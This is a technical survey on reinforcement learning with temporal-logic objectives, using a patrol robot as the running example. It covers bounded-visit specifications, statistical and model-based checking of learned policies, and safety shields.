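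Limiting the probability that a bad event ever happens works better for dangers on the way to a patrol than for dangers during it. If each round independently has the same positive probability of a delay of more than an hour, such a delay almost surely happens eventually. The limit would then rule out the patrol altogether, so a recurring risk needs a limit on its frequency or average instead.

Wagner and colleagues also cite Voloshin and colleagues (2022) and Shah and colleagues (2024), who minimise a cost among the policies that satisfy an omega-regular objective with the highest probability. This is the same ranking that Oura and Ushio use, but without K. The postponement argument applies to every such method. When risk is discounted and the door is reliable, the method can at best find a nearly optimal policy, unless it restricts the policies it considers.

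### Tasks that end

The difficulty largely disappears if the robot has to reach the checkpoint only once. The designer can then sum the risk up to the visit without discounting. Each step of waiting adds 1 to the total, so the robot should go immediately.

*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) studies tasks that end and uses two specifications instead of a cost. Both are "co-safe", meaning that a finite beginning of the path is enough to confirm that they are satisfied. The agent is given all transition probabilities. It maximises the probability of satisfying one specification and must satisfy the other with probability at least τ.

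Their policy has three parts. The agent follows the first until it satisfies either specification. It then has nothing left to trade off, so it switches to one of the other two, which maximises the probability of satisfying the remaining specification. To find the first part, Xuan and Wang use occupancy measures, which are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state before the switch. The expected number of times the agent leaves a state must equal the expected number of times it enters or starts there. This balance, the objective and the constraint are all linear, so a linear program can find the best occupancy measures. The probability of each action in a state is then its occupancy measure divided by the total for that state.

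Xuan and Wang test the method on a 4 × 5 grid, where the robot should visit A and then B, and must visit C with probability at least τ. Each move in the slippery corridors leading to B and C has a 20% chance of trapping the robot in a barrier. Reaching C takes two such moves, so the highest possible τ is 0.8² = 0.64. Up to about τ = 0.21, the robot can pursue A and B first and then go to C, which matches the probability of completing the seven slippery moves on the whole route (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). For higher τ, the robot has to choose at random at a single cell. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds.

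Xuan and Wang note that the switch doesn't extend directly to general LTL. A robot that must satisfy GF r never finishes doing so, so it never reaches a point where it can switch to its other goal.

### Asking for a target instead of the optimum

The missing optimum also affects how a designer should state her request. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) distinguishes between meeting a given target, attaining the best value and calculating that value. It studies games with known probabilities, in which a controller with finite memory faces an opponent. The controller must satisfy a hard specification on every possible path while maximising an expected reward that depends only on which states recur forever.

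In one example, the controller can toss a coin repeatedly until it wins, but the hard specification forbids tossing forever. If the controller stops after N failures, it wins with probability 1 − 1/2^N. It can therefore meet any target below 1 (N = 10 is enough for 0.999), but no finite controller reaches 1.

Even deciding whether a finite controller can attain the best value is difficult. Yamauchi and Tei consider Streett conditions, which are lists of requirements of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so must that". For these conditions, deciding whether a controller can meet a given target is coNP-complete, so a fast algorithm for all cases is unlikely. Deciding whether it can attain the optimum when the optimal value isn't given is P^NP-complete, which is probably harder.

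When a finite controller attains the optimum, the memory it needs can depend on the exact probabilities. The upper limit on memory includes a factor Q, found by taking the common denominator of the transition probabilities in each random state and multiplying these denominators together. Ten states with fair coin tosses give Q = 2^10 = 1,024.

No finite-memory policy minimizes the patrol robot's average risk, although many keep it at or below 1.1. A designer who works without the bound K should therefore specify a target or a tolerance.

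### Dwell times, an unknown model and risk together

Oura and Ushio combine random dwell times and an unknown model with risk factors that can include variability. None of the methods without a bound does all three:

| Method | Random dwell times | Unknown model | Cost or constraint | Main choices in place of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Křetínský and colleagues | no | yes, but possible transitions and a minimum probability known | average reward | ε, γ |
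| Kazemi and colleagues | no | yes | expected average reward | β, c₁, c₂ |
| Wagner and colleagues | no | yes, with a simulator | probability of a second recurring goal | q, ε |
| Xuan and Wang | no | no | probability of a second finite goal | τ |
| Yamauchi and Tei | no | no | expected reward from recurring states | target value |

Such a method may still be possible. A risk factor is a single number for each transition, so the agent can estimate it from observed dwell times and then treat it as an ordinary cost. The method of Křetínský and colleagues seems easiest to extend. The agent would record dwell times during exploration, estimate the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. Their analysis already allows for errors of up to ε/4 in the rewards. To calculate how many observations give this accuracy, the designer would need to know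 enough about the dwell times, for example that they are exponential with rates between two known limits. A full proof would still have to combine these steps.

The method of Kazemi and colleagues is harder to extend because the agent learns directly from each reward. This works if the risk factor is just the mean dwell time, since each observed dwell time is an unbiased estimate of it. But one observation isn't enough to estimate the standard deviation, so the agent would have to keep a running estimate. Its rewards would then change during learning, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

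Both extensions should average the risk per transition, not per minute. With the patrol robot's dwell times, the risk per minute is 2 in the corridor and at the checkpoint, so every policy would have the same average risk per minute.

Replacing the expected long-run average with the variance or conditional value-at-risk of that average would add little for a single patrol. If a finite-memory policy always settles into the same recurring set of states, almost every path has the same long-run average, so its variance is zero and its conditional value-at-risk equals its mean. The average also doesn't show how delays vary along the path. To penalise that variation, the designer has to include variability in the risk factor of each transition, as Oura and Ushio do, or measure risk over finite stretches of the patrol.

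## Checking a learned policy

Most guarantees for these methods apply in the limit of infinite data, but real training stops earlier, so a designer has to check the policy she has. She can run it and count failures, or calculate its behaviour from a model. How much she can learn from the runs depends on whether she has set a bound K.

### What a finite run can show

A monitor is a program that reads the labels of a path as they arrive and gives a verdict as soon as one is certain. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) calls a finite sequence a bad prefix if no continuation satisfies the specification, and a good prefix if every continuation does. Every breach of the bounded objective has a bad prefix, and the counter automaton already serves as a monitor because it detects the breach when it enters the unsafe state.

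GF r has neither good nor bad prefixes, so a monitor for it never reaches a verdict. Bauer's definition of "monitorable" excludes it, but the definition only requires that every prefix have some continuation that leads to a verdict. The Mars rover's specification, G ¬p ∧ GF g, is monitorable because the rover could always drive into the crevasse. A monitor would report that, but it would never report a rover that parks in a safe zone and stops exploring.

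The same problem affects experiments. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trained three simulated robots to loop between two goals forever while avoiding an obstacle. The paper notes that a finite trajectory cannot meaningfully show success at this task, so it counted a 1,000-step episode as successful if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop. Success rates were between 62.5% and 82.5%. By this measure, a robot that stops after its first loop succeeds, although it violates the specification. With a limit on the time between visits, such a robot would fail if it stopped early enough in the episode.

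### Counting breaches

Suppose the designer runs the policy 3,000 times, independently and for 1,000 steps each, and sees no breach. If the breach probability per run were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)^3000, which is about 5% for q = 0.1%. She can therefore be 95% confident that q is below about 0.1%. The exact upper limit after n runs without a breach is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for early medical trials in which no patient has a particular adverse event. A common approximation is 3/n, the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces back to 1975 in the medical literature. If three of the 3,000 runs breach the bound, the upper limit rises to about 0.26%.

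Small tests provide much less evidence. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a robot arm policy that succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, but that result is still compatible with a failure probability of 17%.

The limit also applies only to runs of the tested length. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients a trial studied and for how long, and the same two questions apply to robot tests. With the unreliable door and K = 20, a run of 100 rounds takes about ten hours and has a breach probability of about 0.01%. A test with 3,000 such runs has a 75% chance of showing no breach. If it shows none, the designer would correctly conclude that the breach probability is below 0.1% for ten hours. But the probability is 63% over 12 years, and a breach is almost sure on an infinite path.

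The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance and leave the policy unchanged during the test. If she tests twenty policies and keeps one that happened to show no breach, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Calculating the satisfaction probability

A model can answer the question about GF r that runs cannot. Once the policy is fixed, the product has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The designer then proceeds as follows:

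1. She finds the closed sets, meaning sets of states that the chain never leaves and in which it can get from any state to any other.
2. She checks whether each closed set contains an accepting state of a deterministic Büchi automaton for the specification. Those that do are good.
3. She calculates the probability of reaching a good set.

With probability one, the chain ends up in a closed set and then visits all its states infinitely often, so this probability is exactly the policy's satisfaction probability. To calculate it, she assigns x = 1 to states in good sets and x = 0 to states in the other closed sets. For every remaining state s, she solves

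x(s) = Σ T(s′ | s) x(s′)

where T(s′ | s) is now the transition probability under the fixed policy.

Take the earlier lift, which brings the robot to the reliable door with probability 0.7 and to the unreliable one with probability 0.3. Suppose that the lift also stays on the ground floor with probability 1/2 at each step. The learned policy always tries the reliable door but waits forever in front of the unreliable one. The first floor is then a good closed set, and the corridor on the second is a bad one. On the ground floor,

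x = ½x + ½(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0)

which gives x = 0.7. If the robot also tries the unreliable door, the second closed set includes a checkpoint and x rises to 1.

For the bounded objective, the designer only has to calculate the probability of reaching the unsafe state, which takes polynomial time in the size of the product (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026, in *RECREG*). With K = 20, both policies for the lift score almost exactly 0.7, so the bounded objective cannot distinguish a robot that keeps trying from one that gives up. The designer should therefore compute the satisfaction probability of both objectives.

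A policy learned with a bound uses the counters as memory, so checking it against the original specification requires a chain that tracks the counters alongside the Büchi automaton. For Oura and Ushio's grid, this chain has at most 25 × 443 × 4 = 44,300 states, which is still small. The check also requires specifying what the robot does after a breach, since at the unreliable door this determines whether the probability of satisfying GF r is 1 or 0. Oura and Ushio report neither satisfaction probability for their learned policy.

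### Gaps between visits and total time

The same chain gives the distribution of gaps between visits. The designer starts the chain at the checkpoint, moves the probability forward one step at a time and records how much returns at each step. This distinguishes the robot that always spends 20 steps in the corridor from the one that leaves with probability 0.05 at each step, although both have an average risk of 1.43.

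She should check the total time separately, because neither K nor the long-term risk shows how often a round runs long. With the reliable door and K = 20, a round of the least risky patrol takes 15 minutes on average. But if the dwell times are independent and exponential, one round in 50 takes more than half an hour, which happens about twice a day, and one in 100 takes more than 33 minutes.

If the distribution is hard to calculate, she can estimate it from simulated rounds. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, put a confidence band around the whole distribution. With k independent samples and a permitted error probability δ, the true probability of staying below any given time differs from the observed share by at most

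√( ln(2/δ) / 2k )

For 3,000 samples and 95% confidence, the confidence band extends about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the observed distribution. The true 95% quantile therefore lies between the observed 92.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The band gives no upper limit for the 99% quantile, because 99% plus 2.5 points exceeds 100%. Getting one from the band takes about 18,500 samples. A designer who needs only one quantile can get a tighter limit, because the band has to cover all quantiles at once. With 95% confidence, the 99% quantile is no higher than the 21st longest of the 3,000 times.

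Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst cases, is harder to bound. Budde and colleagues bound it on both sides, but they define it over the lowest outcomes, which are the worst ones when the quantity is a reward. The worst travel times are the longest, and the band allows up to 2.5% of trips to take longer than any observed, with nothing in the data to limit how much longer. Means have the same problem. In one of their examples, 1,000 runs gave a mean of 12.90 with a lower bound of 11.82 and no upper bound. To get an upper bound, the designer needs a known maximum time or an assumption about the distribution.

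### A dangerous transition that never occurred

All calculations from a model depend on the model including every possible transition. Oura and Ushio's agent treats an action as safe until it has seen the action lead out of the estimated region. If an action has a dangerous outcome with probability 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing that outcome in 1,000 tries, and a 5% chance of never seeing it in 3,000.

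When there are many such actions, the agent is likely to miss at least one dangerous outcome. If it tries each of 100 actions 3,000 times, it has only a 0.6% chance of finding all the dangerous outcomes. It needs to try each action about 7,600 times to have a 95% chance of finding them all.

Minimising risk can make the error worse. Suppose the patrol robot's door jams in one attempt out of 1,000, and K = 2. The true winning region is empty, because two jams in a row always breach the bound. But if the agent has never seen a jam at counter 2, "go" survives there, and the whole region looks safe. The agent then prefers to wait once before each attempt:

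| Policy | Long-term risk in the learned model | Breach per round | Breach within 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait once, then go | 36.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Go at once | 52.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The risks leave out the rare jams. The lower-risk policy uses up its only spare step in every round, so it depends on the one action that the agent misjudged.

Testing the policy on the real door would reveal the error, since about 285 of 3,000 runs of 100 rounds each would show a breach. A simulator built from the agent's own data would hide the error, because it would be missing the same transition as the data. Pooling observations across counter values would also help, because a jam at counter 1 already shows that "go" is unsafe at counter 2.

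### Shields that block actions

A shield checks each proposed action before the agent takes it and replaces the action if it is too dangerous. Goodall and Belardinelli train two policies, one that maximises reward and a backup that minimises the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state. At step t, the shield allows the proposed action only if the probability of a violation, with the backup in control from the next step on, is below a threshold ε_t. Otherwise the backup chooses the action. The thresholds have a finite sum of at most ε, the total risk that the designer permits. One suitable choice is

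ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

This works for the bounded objective because a breach is a definite event, and the shield can limit its probability. One of the experiments has a similar deadline. In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton needs 31 states.

The printed theorem states that the total violation probability is at most ε, but its conditions are slightly too weak to guarantee this. They limit the backup's risk at the start to ε and the sum of the thresholds to ε, so the two together can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 1% and every first action fails with probability 0.9%, after which the backup is safe. The first threshold is 0.61%, so the shield switches to the backup, which takes the same 0.9% risk. At the next step, the shield permits an action with a risk of 0.15%, and the total exceeds 1%. The designer can avoid this by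 requiring the sum of the starting risk and all the thresholds to be at most ε.

How well the shield protects the agent depends on what it knows:

- In the exact mode, it knows all transition probabilities and can protect the agent from the first step of training.
- In the model-based mode, it estimates them. The guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every state and action, and assumes that dangerous actions show their danger within a known number of steps H.
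- In the model-free mode, it learns the risk directly, and the guarantee holds only in the limit.

The second mode requires on the order of (H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ) visits to each state-action pair, where ε′ is an accuracy below the threshold and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 25 states, 4 actions, H = 21, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 840 million visits per pair, ignoring constant factors, and the agent has no guarantee while it collects them.

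The horizon H is also hard to choose for a patrol. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest the longest distance from the automaton's initial state to the unsafe one, which is about 20 steps for K = 20. At the unreliable door, the probability of a breach is about one in a million within 20 steps, but it is 1 over an infinite path. The infinite-horizon guarantee cannot apply there because even the backup eventually breaches the bound. For a mission with a fixed length of T steps, the shield can use a threshold of ε/T at each step.

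In small test environments, the modes that Goodall and Belardinelli compared with other methods almost always reached the required safety probability. The exceptions were mostly in larger state spaces. In a simplified Pac-Man game that required a probability of 0.99, the exact mode reached 0.997. In *Seaquest*, a version with neural networks scored higher than two other safe learning methods and had few violations. Its guarantee depends on the networks predicting the game accurately.

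### Learning which actions to avoid

Manganaris and colleagues extract the safety part of a specification from its Büchi automaton. They look for automaton states from which no accepting state is reachable and forbid the labels that lead to them. The agent learns one function for reward and another for the lowest future safety margin, where a negative margin means a violation. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted margin is above a limit, normally zero.

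On tasks with safety constraints, the success rate was 75.4% when the agent learned the lowest margin and 4.6% when it learned the usual discounted sum of costs. But learning the lowest margin converges only in the limit, and the agent takes some random actions to explore, so it may violate the constraints during training.

A limit of zero is also too weak when outcomes are random, because the method uses the expected margin. If the margin is 1 on safe paths and −1 on unsafe ones, an action that leads to a violation 40% of the time has an expected margin of 0.2 and passes. To keep the violation probability below 1%, the designer would need a limit of 0.98.

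The automaton determines what the method can forbid. The Büchi automaton for GF r has no dead end, so the method forbids nothing, and only the reward keeps the robot visiting the checkpoint. With the bound, the unsafe state is a dead end, and the method learns to avoid waiting too long.

### Shields that push the agent on

Shields that work by blocking dangerous actions require a safety condition, but not all shields do. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for all omega-regular objectives. It requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. The shield forbids some actions outright and requires the agent to eventually stop taking others. A third group contains actions that the agent must keep taking if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. The patrol robot's "go" action belongs to this group.

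No single wait violates GF r, so the shield can't simply block waiting. Instead, it counts how often the robot has been in the corridor without trying the door, and adds γ times this count to the weight of "go" (γ is a strength setting here, not a discount factor). It then rescales the weights to probabilities and removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ. Suppose the original policy goes with probability 0.01, and the designer sets γ = 0.01 and θ = 0.1. The probability of "go" then stays at or below θ for the first 11 steps, so the shield removes it, and the robot waits about 17 times on average before it tries the door.

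Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough γ and θ keep the discounted reward as close as desired to the original policy's, if the specification is achievable from every state. For the patrol robot, this again means visiting less often.

The settings also limit how long the robot can wait. After 890 steps without an attempt, the probability of waiting falls to 0.1 and the shield removes that option, so the robot has to go. With γ = 0.1, this happens after 89 steps. With the reliable door, the designer has therefore bounded the gap between visits without choosing K directly.
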